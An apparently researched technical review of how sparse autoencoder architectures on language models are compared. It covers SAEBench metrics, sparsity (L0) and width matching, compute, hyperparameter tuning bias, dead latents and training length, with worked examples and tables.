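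The effects of width mostly carry over from the 2B model to the 9B model. In both models, wider SAEs do better on loss recovered and automated interpretability, and worse on absorption, SCR and TPP.

Sparse probing is an exception within Gemma-2-2B. In the December 2024 part of their post, Karvonen and colleagues report that wider dictionaries are strictly worse in early layers, but that results in later layers are mixed. The best L0 for sparse probing also varies significantly between layers. Because of these rank reversals, someone who uses sparse probing to choose a width or an L0 at layer 5 may choose wrongly for layer 19.

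None of this shows whether the choice of layer changes the ranking of architectures, because every Gemma Scope SAE is a JumpReLU SAE. The same post recommends testing new architectures at several layers, but the SAEBench architecture panel covers only one layer per model.

### A model with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined SAEs on untrained models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Their work prompted a similar experiment in SAEBench, in which Karvonen and colleagues trained two sets of 16k TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, for 100 million tokens each. One set used the trained model, and the other used the same network before training, when its weights were random and it had learned no concepts.

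The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR than those for the random model, which did about as well as raw activation entries, or worse. On automated interpretability, the trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher. Heap and colleagues used a different scoring method, which may partly explain why they found no distinction between the two sets.

A random model has no predictive performance to recover, so Karvonen and colleagues needed a new measure of reconstruction. They measured how far the SAE's reconstruction shifts the model's predictions (the KL divergence), divided this by the shift caused by replacing the activations with zeros, and subtracted the result from one. The trained model's SAEs scored much higher on this normalized measure, although their reconstructions shifted the predictions more in absolute terms. Normalizing reversed the order, but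 SAEBench was never meant to rank SAEs on different models against each other.

The strangest result came from TPP, which gave higher scores to the SAEs on the random model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading this as a fault in the metric. TPP measures changes in the accuracy of classifiers trained on one model's activations, and classifiers on the random model start with much lower accuracy.

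The lower starting point can't be the whole explanation. On the sparse probing tasks, a classifier that reads the full activation reaches 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. If the TPP classifiers are similar and guessing gives 50%, accuracy can fall by 44 points on the trained model but only 34 on the random one. That should make a high TPP score harder to get on the random model. Perhaps the random model's classifiers get more examples right by a narrow margin, so deleting a few latents causes more errors.

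Whatever the cause, comparing TPP scores across models is unsound, because each model has its own classifiers and TPP doesn't correct for how easily each classifier is disrupted. SAEs on the same model are scored with the same classifiers, so a higher score at least means a larger targeted effect on them. The result neither supports nor invalidates a TPP ranking within one model.

Given the 84% figure, high classifier accuracy on Pythia-160M would be weak evidence that the model represents professions well enough for SCR. Random layers still give different words different activations, so a classifier can recognize a nurse's biography from words such as "hospital" even if the model has learned no concept of the profession.

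### Scores that do not transfer between models

The noise measurements by Chanin also give average scores for public SAEs on three model families, all with the same evaluation settings.

| | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE width | 32k | 16k | 32k |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.690 | 0.763 | 0.742 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.700 | 0.756 | 0.782 |
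| Automated interpretability | 0.868 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.181 | 0.363 | 0.163 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.026 |

GPT-2 small is by far the weakest of the three models, but its SAE has the highest automated interpretability score. Llama-3.1-8B is the strongest, and its SAE has the lowest SCR and TPP scores. Model ability alone therefore doesn't determine SCR scores. The SAEs also differ in width, training and design, and width alone can make a large difference. At the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, the 65k Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.263 on SCR, 0.1 below the 16k one. The table therefore doesn't show which SAE is best or which model is easiest to interpret.

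RAVEL has no scores here because SAEBench's RAVEL code uses entity sets and prompt templates written specifically for Gemma-2-2B. Chanin had to leave it out for GPT-2 and Llama. Ghosh and colleagues had the same problem with Pythia and Qwen models, for which SAEBench supports neither RAVEL nor unlearning. One of Matryoshka's five published wins is on RAVEL, and checking that win on another model family would require writing a new version of the test.

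The evidence about the metrics is also narrow, because both of Chanin's training panels use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A metric that separates SAEs well there may do worse on other layers or models.

### Newer models

Few published studies repeat the architecture comparison on newer models, and they neither confirm nor overturn the Gemma-2-2B order. The closest is the October 2026 study by Ghosh and colleagues, which applied SAEBench to ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. It includes layer 6 of Pythia, where results would help explain the missing SCR advantage. But the study was designed to compare data budgets within each architecture, not to rank the architectures. Its sparsity settings also make them hard to rank. One of its ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B has an L0 of about 1,290, while the other three architectures have L0 targets of 80 and 160.

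Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five architectures (not including Matryoshka) and six L0 values for each model. They ranked each model's SAEs by automated interpretability and by steering. Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activation to push the model's output towards a concept. They then computed Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

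The τ between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen-2.5-3B. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 61%, 65% and 73% of pairs. These differences are weak evidence that interpretability is a better guide to steering on Qwen. With 30 SAEs per model, chance alone gives τ a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the gap between the highest and lowest values is only about 1.3 times the standard deviation expected for such a difference. Across the three models, BatchTopK had the most consistent steering gains when the researchers selected latents by their effect on the model's next-token predictions. This result applies only to that selection method and is not evidence about Matryoshka.

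Larger panels don't necessarily help. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested more than 600 SAEs, including the SAEBench panel for both models. In their interpretability test, a judge model reads a latent's description and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate it. Averaged over the four groups of latents in their architecture table, p-anneal scores highest at 69%, Matryoshka scores 65%, and JumpReLU scores lowest at 58%. But the table pools SAEs from different language models, which alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose architecture A scores 72 on one model and 62 on a harder one, while B scores 70 and 60. If three quarters of A's SAEs are on the harder model and B's are evenly split, A's pooled average is 64.5 and B's is 65, even though A is better on both models.

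Public SAE collections cover many newer models, but they usually have one design per model family. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. As *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes, these SAEs were also trained with a Matryoshka loss. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. These collections are well suited to comparing layers and model sizes, but comparing a Gemma 3 SAE with a Qwen SAE changes both the SAE architecture and the subject model.

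Some later architecture comparisons return to the original setting. *CE-Bench* (2025) tests six architectures and finds the highest interpretability for TopK and p-anneal, but it uses 65k SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and excludes Matryoshka. A better starting point for a new test is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which trains ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, all on the same 500 million tokens. Measuring SCR and absorption on a similar set of SAEs would show whether Matryoshka's two largest leads extend beyond Gemma.

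## Comparing architectures at equal sparsity

Even on the same subject model and layer, two SAEs are hard to compare if one activates more latents per token, because extra active latents make reconstruction easier whatever the architecture. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 as a function of width and k, the number of active latents per token (L0). By that formula, going from k = 32 to k = 64 at a width of 65k lowers the error from 0.445 to 0.401, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. Keeping k = 32 and quadrupling the width lowers it to 0.395. Doubling L0 therefore reduces the error about as much as quadrupling the width.

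Karvonen and colleagues found that many SAEBench metrics correlate strongly with sparsity, so two SAEs may differ in score only because they differ in L0. They therefore recommend training each new architecture at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines.

### Ways to match L0

Evaluators can match L0 in at least five ways, which don't always produce the same winner:

- compare SAEs that had the same target L0;
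- plot each SAE at its measured L0 and compare the curves;
- estimate each architecture's score at one common L0 by interpolating between its SAEs;
- average each architecture's scores over a band of L0 values;
- compare each architecture at the L0 where it scores best.

Matching by target L0 is easiest, but SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty can miss the target by a lot. L0 also changes unevenly with the penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on synthetic data with an average of 11 active features per input, and L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties. An evaluator who tries evenly spaced penalties may get several SAEs with nearly the same L0 and none with the L0 they wanted.

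Here is an invented example of what a missed target can do. An evaluator trains one TopK SAE and two JumpReLU SAEs and measures their reconstruction errors:

| Architecture | Target L0 | Measured L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 80 | 80 | 0.19 |
| JumpReLU | 40 | 50 | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU | 80 | 128 | 0.16 |

At a target of 80, JumpReLU wins by 0.16 to 0.19, but with 60% more active latents. To compare architectures at an L0 of 128, Gao and colleagues interpolated along straight lines on logarithmic axes. On such axes, 80 is exactly halfway between 50 and 128, so the estimated JumpReLU error at an L0 of 80 is the geometric mean of the two measured errors:

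$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.16} = 0.20$$

TopK now has the lower error, by 0.01. The type of interpolation can also change the ranking. A straight line on ordinary axes gives JumpReLU an error of about 0.215, so a TopK error of 0.21 would have put TopK ahead on ordinary axes but behind on logarithmic ones. When a lead is this small, the evaluator needs another JumpReLU SAE with an L0 near 80.

Averaging over a band of L0 values has a similar problem. Suppose two architectures have identical curves of error against L0, but one has SAEs at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160 and the other at 60, 110 and 190. The second gets a lower average error only because its SAEs have more active latents. Karvonen and colleagues chart scores averaged between L0 40 and 200 to show the effect of width, and warn that the chart isn't meant for comparing architectures, whose L0 values are distributed differently.

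Evaluators can also change a trained SAE's L0 without retraining it, for example by keeping only its 50 largest latents on each token. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and then cutting its L0 this way sometimes works better than training it with a stronger penalty. A ReLU baseline that reaches a low L0 only through its penalty may therefore perform worse than it could. The method is less suitable for raising L0, because a TopK SAE reconstructs slightly better just above the k it was trained with, but much worse as k increases further.

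Comparing each architecture at its own best L0 suits someone who can choose any L0. This makes little sense for reconstruction, which nearly always improves with more active latents. It is more useful for some other scores, which peak at a moderate L0.

### How the order changes with L0

The SAEBench panel covers a wide enough range of L0 to show where the order of the architectures changes. These are the main changes that Karvonen and colleagues report for the 65k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

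| Score | Lower L0 | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Clear order of all seven architectures below 100 | Most nearly tied from 100 to 500, with p-anneal and ReLU behind |
| The five metrics that Matryoshka leads | Matryoshka first from 40 to 200 | Matryoshka often not first above 200 |
| 1-sparse probing | Matryoshka first from 40 to 200 | ReLU has the highest scores of all above 200 |

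The architectures' scores on loss recovered mostly converge as L0 rises, so their ranking at an L0 of 50 matters little when choosing an SAE with an L0 of 300. The dependence on L0 is more serious for Matryoshka, whose lead holds only within the usual L0 range.

The matching rule can change which architecture scores highest on sparse probing. Matryoshka does when architectures are matched within the usual L0 range, but ReLU does when each architecture is allowed its best L0. ReLU's lead could be partly luck, because default sparse probing scores are noisy and close together.

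TPP and RAVEL scores are highest at an L0 above 400, far outside the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate. SCR is similar to TPP in design but doesn't show this pattern. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, so RAVEL is the better evidence. An architecture that overshoots its target L0 therefore gets an unearned advantage on TPP and RAVEL, and probably a disadvantage on automated interpretability, which often benefits from a low L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across the metrics.

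The comparison between JumpReLU and BatchTopK also depends on the range of L0 tested. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained both on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for a billion tokens and scored them on sparse probing with 16 latents. The two did about equally well up to an L0 of 100, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. They suspect that JumpReLU benefits from having a separate threshold for each latent, while BatchTopK uses one cutoff for all of them.

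The same L0 can also be a different share of the activation size on different subject models. The SAEBench target of 640 is 28% of the activation size on Gemma-2-2B but 83% on Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 entries. On GPT-2 small, which has the same activation size as Pythia-160M, Gao and colleagues found that higher k improved their probing scores up to a point, but that the scores got worse at k = 512, where many latents were active on a large share of tokens. The top of the L0 range on Pythia is therefore probably not a useful setting for any architecture.

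### Does better reconstruction at equal L0 mean a better SAE?

Papers that propose a new architecture usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and show that the new curve is lower than the old ones. The argument for treating this as evidence of better latents goes roughly as follows:

1. Each activation is a sum of a few of the model's true feature directions.
2. An SAE whose latents match those directions can reconstruct the activation from a few latents.
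3. An SAE with wrong directions needs more latents for the same accuracy, so at equal L0 it has a larger error.
4. Therefore, of two SAEs with the same L0, the one with the smaller error has latents closer to the true features.

Step 3 already requires equal widths, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything with one active latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that steps 2 and 3 can fail even at equal width if the SAE's L0 is lower than the number of features actually active.

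One experiment used a toy model with 50 known features, which point in perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together and others tend not to. An average input has 11 active features, so the true L0 is 11. A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 11 learned all the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

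The researchers then built an SAE by hand whose latents are exactly the true features, set its L0 to 5 as well, and measured both SAEs on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE, with its mixed-up latents, had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the hand-built one. The trained SAE also reconstructed better at the other L0 values below 11, so anyone choosing by reconstruction in that range would reject the SAE with the true features.

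The reason is easiest to see with two features and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. Suppose feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, both features occur together 40% of the time, and otherwise neither occurs. Each has strength 1. If the SAE has one pure latent per feature, it makes no error when feature 1 is alone, but when both are present it misses one of them, for an error of 1. Its expected error is 0.4. Now tilt the first latent towards feature 2, so that it points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2. It is slightly wrong in both cases, but the expected error is much lower:

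$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

The SAE could reduce the error to zero by using one latent for feature 1 alone and the other for the two features together, which would leave no latent for feature 2 alone.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version for TopK SAEs with any number of perpendicular features. Start with the true features and tilt latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε. Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features. On inputs where latent i is active and feature j is present but its own latent didn't make the top K, the error from these two features is

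$$E(\varepsilon) = \frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}$$

At ε = 0, the slope of the error is $-2 m_i m_j$, which is negative, so a small tilt reduces the error. On all other inputs, the tilt leaves the error unchanged or adds a term proportional to ε², which is negligible for small ε. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the true features even if it starts there. The proof only requires that some inputs have more than K active features. For a plain TopK SAE, this can hold even when K equals the average number of active features, because some inputs have more than the average.

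The proof doesn't match the experiments exactly. It predicts that a latent will mix in any feature that ever occurs alongside its own. In a smaller toy model with five features, the SAEs mixed in only correlated features, with a negative sign where the correlation was negative. The trained SAEs have bias terms, which the proof leaves out. A bias can supply a missing feature's average contribution, which probably left only the correlations for the latents to capture.

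Telling whether a real SAE's L0 is too low requires knowing the true L0, which nobody does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between the decoder directions of all pairs of latents, which should rise when many latents contain pieces of the same features. In the toy model, this average is lowest at the true L0. In SAEs of width 32k on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200, and sparse probing scores also peak near that L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer in the SAEBench panel, they put the correct L0 at around 200 to 250.

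If that is right, SAEBench ranks architectures by reconstruction most clearly below an L0 of 100, where reconstruction is least trustworthy. But the estimate is rough. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap barely changes over a wide range of L0, and the researchers trust the measure more for ruling out values that are much too low than for finding the best one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to activate too often and others too rarely, so there may be no single correct value.

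The best L0 may also differ between the SAEs in a comparison. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso halved the SAE's width in the 50-feature toy model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, because the narrower SAE had fewer features to represent. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was lowest near 200 for BatchTopK but between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. By this measure, comparing both at an L0 of 200 would put only BatchTopK at its best setting. This is a reason to compare whole curves, or each architecture at its own best L0, instead of picking one common value.

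#### Evidence from trained architectures

One could defend the usual curves by arguing that no training method produces the hand-built SAE, so the toy model doesn't show that reconstruction ranks real architectures incorrectly. Larger synthetic tests compare trained architectures, but their results conflict.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained five architectures on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features and a true L0 of 34. They trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45, using a controller that adjusts the sparsity penalty during training to reach the target. The Matching Pursuit SAE, which subtracts each latent's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka reconstructed poorly but recovered the features best, except at low L0, where many of its latents never activated. The ranking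 of trained SAEs at equal L0 can therefore reverse depending on whether they are scored on reconstruction or feature recovery. When the features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit reconstructed even better but its latents got worse, so it was probably fitting the overlaps instead of the features.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different result on the same benchmark for TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. At k = 20, the order is the same for reconstruction and feature recovery: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka. At k = 100, only JumpReLU and BatchTopK change places, and their reconstruction scores differ by just 0.002. Matryoshka is last in feature recovery, although it was first in the other study. The two studies used different recovery measures, and *Sanity Checks* reused the training settings from its own earlier experiments, so Matryoshka's low rank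 may reflect the training setup more than the architecture. *Sanity Checks* also left out Matching Pursuit, which had the largest conflict between the two orders in the other study.

Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity–reconstruction curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating SAEs. The best case for using it is that an SAE that loses most of the activation can't explain what the model does with it, and that reconstruction is measured far more precisely than anything else in the suite. But this defence drops step 4 of the argument, since it treats good reconstruction as a minimum standard, not a way to rank the SAEs that meet it. Even the minimum standard has to be loose, because the SAE with the true features would fail if it had to match the best curve at every L0.

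### Matching width and compute

Comparisons between architectures need to match width as well as L0. Gao and colleagues say that comparing reconstruction errors across widths is unfair because a wider SAE has more latents to choose from and can reach a lower error more easily. They also note that the latents are the useful product of training, so an architecture shouldn't get credit for good reconstruction that comes from width alone.

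As width grows from 4k to 65k, most architectures in the SAEBench panel show the same gains and losses as the Gemma Scope SAEs. Matryoshka differs on two metrics, as its absorption score gets only slightly worse and its SCR score generally rises. An evaluator who tests only 4k SAEs could therefore miss much of its advantage.

Karvonen and colleagues think the other architectures get worse with width because wide SAEs split general concepts into many specific latents, while Matryoshka's nested dictionaries preserve the general ones. They also tested whether SCR scores fall simply because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a wider SAE. When they deleted anywhere from 5 to 500 latents, the non-hierarchical architectures mostly still got worse from 16k to 65k. The exception was ReLU, whose SCR score improved with width, as Matryoshka's did, though it started with the lowest score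 of any architecture.

Comparing widths also requires choosing whether to match training tokens or compute. Every SAE in the panel trained on 500 million tokens, and compute per token grows in proportion to width, so a 65k SAE used about 16 times as much compute as a 4k one. With equal compute, the 4k SAE could have trained on 8 billion tokens. But matching tokens can also be unfair to the wider SAE. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 and 0.65 on GPT-4. By that rule, a 65k SAE needs five to six times as many tokens as a 4k one.

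Too little training could therefore explain some of the losses at 65k, but it probably isn't the main cause. Karvonen and colleagues scored their 16k TopK and ReLU SAEs during training and found that many metrics were close to their final values after 50 million tokens. Matryoshka also improved on SCR with the same 500 million training tokens. Nobody has repeated the width comparison at equal compute, so the published trends hold only for a fixed number of tokens.

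The choice between equal width and equal compute can reverse a ranking. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split an SAE into several smaller "expert" SAEs, with a router that sends each activation to just one of them. This saves compute because the other experts do nothing on that token. The researchers compared Switch SAEs with TopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 8 to 128:

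| What is matched | Latents in the TopK SAE | Latents in the Switch SAE | Better reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per activation | 24,576 | 49,152 to 196,608 | Switch |
| Width | 24,576 | 24,576 | TopK |

At equal width, the Switch SAEs did worse than the TopK SAEs but used 16 to 128 times less compute per activation. They probably did worse because different experts have to learn copies of the same features. Between 5% and 10% of their latents had a near-duplicate, while the TopK SAEs had none. At equal compute, the Switch SAEs did better, but they had two to eight times as many latents, an advantage of the kind Gao and colleagues consider unfair.

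Counting training steps instead of compute can have a similar effect. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares the usual one-layer SAE encoder with larger neural networks that do the same job, on small synthetic problems where the correct latent activations are known. The larger networks learned faster per training step and ended up more accurate, but each step took more compute. They passed the SAE's final accuracy only after a certain amount of total compute, which was about the same for networks of different sizes.

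Someone with a fixed training budget should compare architectures at equal compute. Someone who has to inspect or label every latent should compare them at equal width, because that work grows in proportion to the number of latents.

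## How much each method is tuned and trained

A comparison between two architectures can be unfair even when they have the same L0, width and number of training tokens, because the learning rate, the starting weights or an extra loss term may suit one better than the other. Evaluators usually try to make the comparison fair either by training every architecture with the same recipe or by putting the same effort into finding a good recipe for each.

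### A shared recipe or equal effort

Karvonen and colleagues used a shared recipe for SAEBench:

| Setting | Value for all seven architectures |
|---|---|
| Training data | 500 million tokens of the Pile, in the same order |
| Batch size | 2,048 activations, so about 244,000 training steps |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴, rising from zero over the first 1,000 steps and falling to zero over the last 20% of training |
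| Sparsity penalty, where there is one | rises from zero over the first 5,000 steps |

The case for this is that when two SAEs differ only in architecture, only the architecture or chance variation between training runs can explain a difference in their scores. Nobody can favour a method by trying more settings on it. This approach also takes much less compute, since trying five learning rates for each SAE would have meant over a thousand training runs instead of over 200.

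Training every method with the same recipe may favor the method that recipe was developed for. For example, a learning rate tuned on ReLU SAEs could be too high for JumpReLU, which would make JumpReLU look worse than it is. All seven architectures in the SAEBench panel use the same learning rate, so the results can't show how much any of them would gain from a rate tuned for it.

A shared recipe also can't cover settings that only one architecture has, so someone has to choose those separately. JumpReLU, for instance, needs a bandwidth, which is the range around each threshold where the estimated gradient is nonzero. Ghosh and colleagues, who mostly follow the SAEBench configuration, set it to 0.001. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 1.0 on synthetic data, after tuning several JumpReLU settings to work better there. Some of that gap is probably due to the different scale of the activations.

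Equal tuning effort is hard to measure, and it can favor methods with more settings, because they have more to gain from tuning. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026), a study of sparse activation functions outside the SAE literature, compares TopK, whose k is selected on validation data, with ReLU, which has no comparable setting. The comparison therefore partly reflects "the freedom to tune". The study repeats it at fixed sparsity levels with no selection, and recommends that result to strict readers.

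SAE papers can have the same imbalance. For each combination of model, width and L0, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) lists four settings for its new sparse coding method and one for the ReLU baseline. The baseline's one setting is the penalty that brings it to the right L0. The new method may win because of its extra settings, but the comparison can't confirm this or rule it out.

Separately tuned baselines also make it hard to compare results across papers. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes reported sparsity improvements of roughly twofold over a ReLU baseline for both Gated SAEs and end-to-end training, which optimizes an SAE for its effect on the subject model's output. Without a matched comparison, these results don't show which method is better.

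### Picking the best of several runs

Tuning inflates scores even when it achieves nothing. Suppose two architectures are equally good, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation σ of 0.01. An evaluator trains the first architecture once. They train the second ten times, with small changes that make no real difference, and report the best run. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected advantage of the best of n runs over a single run is

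$$E[\max(x_1, \dots, x_n)] - \mu = c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_2 \approx 0.56,\quad c_5 \approx 1.16,\quad c_{10} \approx 1.54$$

The second architecture therefore leads by about 0.015 on average. It also wins ten times out of eleven, since each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best.

Giving both architectures ten runs removes the bias from reporting the best run only if their scores are equally noisy. If one has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the other 0.01, their best runs will score about 0.031 and 0.015 above their respective averages. A better remedy is to choose the settings with one set of training seeds and report scores from new seeds.

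Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, tuned the L0 of their main baselines for comparison with BeFOND, the design they propose. BeFOND has no encoder and instead finds the active latents for each input by repeatedly adjusting its estimate. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they used a pilot run with seed 0 to narrow each BatchTopK and Matryoshka baseline to two L0 values, then trained five new seeds at each value. Their main table reports the value with the better five-seed average, which slightly favours the baselines.

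At a width of 524k, BeFOND scored 0.789 on sae-probes at k = 1, and the best baseline, Matryoshka, scored 0.774. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.002 for both, so picking the best of ten runs would add only about 0.003, too little to explain the 0.015 lead. At 16k, BeFOND led by just 0.003, which could easily be chance.

The methods were still not tuned equally. BeFOND's learning rate fell during training and several of its other settings changed with width, while the baselines kept a constant learning rate.

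The same experiment gives a different answer from SAEBench on RAVEL, where Karvonen and colleagues found Matryoshka best for L0 between 40 and 200. Vafaii and colleagues let each architecture use the L0 that suited it:

| Width | BatchTopK RAVEL score (L0) | Matryoshka RAVEL score (L0) |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.729 (400) | 0.731 (400) |
| 65k | 0.745 (800) | 0.737 (400) |
| 131k | 0.751 (600) | 0.739 (400) |
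| 524k | 0.748 (800) | 0.743 (400) |

BatchTopK leads Matryoshka at the three larger widths, most clearly at 131k, where the standard deviations between seeds are 0.003 and 0.002. At a width of 65k, the scores are 0.740 and 0.737 when both use an L0 of 400. That gap is too small to separate them, so much of BatchTopK's lead at that width comes from using an L0 of 800. The setup also differs from SAEBench in that training lasted only 50 million tokens and Matryoshka had only two or three nested dictionaries. The result suggests that Matryoshka's published win on RAVEL depends on keeping L0 in the usual range, but doesn't refute it.

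For SAEBench's unlearning metric, the evaluator tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, from two activation thresholds, two numbers of latents and four strengths. The score is the best result that passes an accuracy filter on unrelated subjects. An SAE that does less damage to those subjects has more results left after the filter, and so more chances of a lucky high score.

### Repairing dead latents

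A dead latent is one that never activates, so it wastes part of the dictionary. The number of dead latents can depend as much on the training recipe as on the architecture.

Dead latents caused Matryoshka SAEs' weak results at low L0 in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench tests. The usual fix, from Gao and colleagues, is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. It works less well for Matryoshka because it uses the error of the whole SAE, while a dead latent among the first 128 should be trained on the much larger error of the smallest dictionary.

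Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m \,\big\| \hat{e}_m - (x - \hat{x}_m) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $x - \hat{x}_m$ is the error left by the first m latents, and $\hat{e}_m$ is a reconstruction of that error using only the dead latents that the m-latent dictionary adds to the next smaller one. The factor $s_m$ shrinks the loss when few latents are dead. The change reduced but did not eliminate dead latents, and it improved Matryoshka's scores, especially at low L0. Testing Matryoshka only with the usual loss would therefore have overstated how much of this weakness comes from the architecture.

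Their L0 controller also removes a source of unequal effort, because a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can reach its target L0 in one run and the evaluator doesn't have to train several and choose among them. After each training step, the controller compares a running average of L0 with the target. It raises the sparsity penalty by up to 0.03% if L0 is too high and lowers it if L0 is too low. It makes much smaller changes when L0 is already moving towards the target, to avoid overshooting.

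### Retuning older architectures

An appendix to the BeFOND paper provides the best evidence on how much tuning matters. Vafaii and colleagues first trained BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with plain recipes on SynthSAEBench data, using 16,384 latents for 16,384 true features. They then retrained all three with recipes from a public collection of tuned SAEs. They scored the SAEs by GT-MCC, the average cosine similarity between latents and the true features they are paired with.

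| Architecture | GT-MCC, plain | GT-MCC, retuned | Dead latents, plain | Dead latents, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.484 | 0.861 | 8,069 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.590 | 0.841 | 4,923 | 495 |
| BatchTopK | 0.535 | 0.812 | 1,577 | 504 |

After retraining, JumpReLU went from last of the three to first. This reverses the ranking of the architectures, though it is not strictly a rank reversal because retraining produces new SAEs. BeFOND still leads with 0.897, but its lead over the best of the three fell from 0.307 to 0.036. The main text's comparison uses the plain recipes.

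The new recipes make several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of each one. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, training periodically resets inactive latents to point towards what the SAE reconstructs badly. For BatchTopK, training keeps each latent's strongest activation in a batch among the active ones, so that rarely used latents keep learning. The learning rate falls towards the end of training. The target L0 also changed. For Matryoshka, it rose from about 20 to 35, compared with a true L0 of 34 in the data.

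Each retuned score comes from a single seed. The gains of 0.25 or more are far too large to be noise, since the plain versions varied by less than 0.02 across three seeds. JumpReLU's lead of 0.02 over Matryoshka is much less certain. It also depends on the measure, because Matryoshka detected the rarest quarter of the features much better, with an F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of 0.846 compared with 0.729 for JumpReLU.

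Tuning changed the results of every older architecture by more than the original differences between them. Results on real activations may be less sensitive to tuning, and no comparable retuning exists for the SAEBench panel. But half of JumpReLU's latents were dead under the plain recipe, and an evaluator who sees that in a baseline should fix its training before ranking it.

### How long the SAEs train

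Most scores rise early in training and then level off, but absorption scores can get worse. Ghosh and colleagues trained 12 ReLU configurations on Gemma-2-2B with budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens. All 12 had a worse absorption score at 500 million tokens than at 5 million, by 0.098 on average (p < 0.001). BatchTopK's average fell by 0.032, which is not statistically significant, but the comparison included only four configurations.

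For the 65k SAEs with a target L0 of 80, the gap between architectures changed a lot with the budget (higher is better for both scores):

| Score | Architecture | 5M tokens | 50M tokens | 500M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | BatchTopK | 0.899 | 0.883 | 0.750 |
| Absorption | JumpReLU | 0.873 | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | 0.925 | 0.974 | 0.980 |
| SCR, N = 20 | BatchTopK | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.261 |
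| SCR, N = 20 | JumpReLU | 0.369 | 0.308 | 0.255 |
| SCR, N = 20 | Matryoshka | 0.399 | 0.428 | 0.433 |

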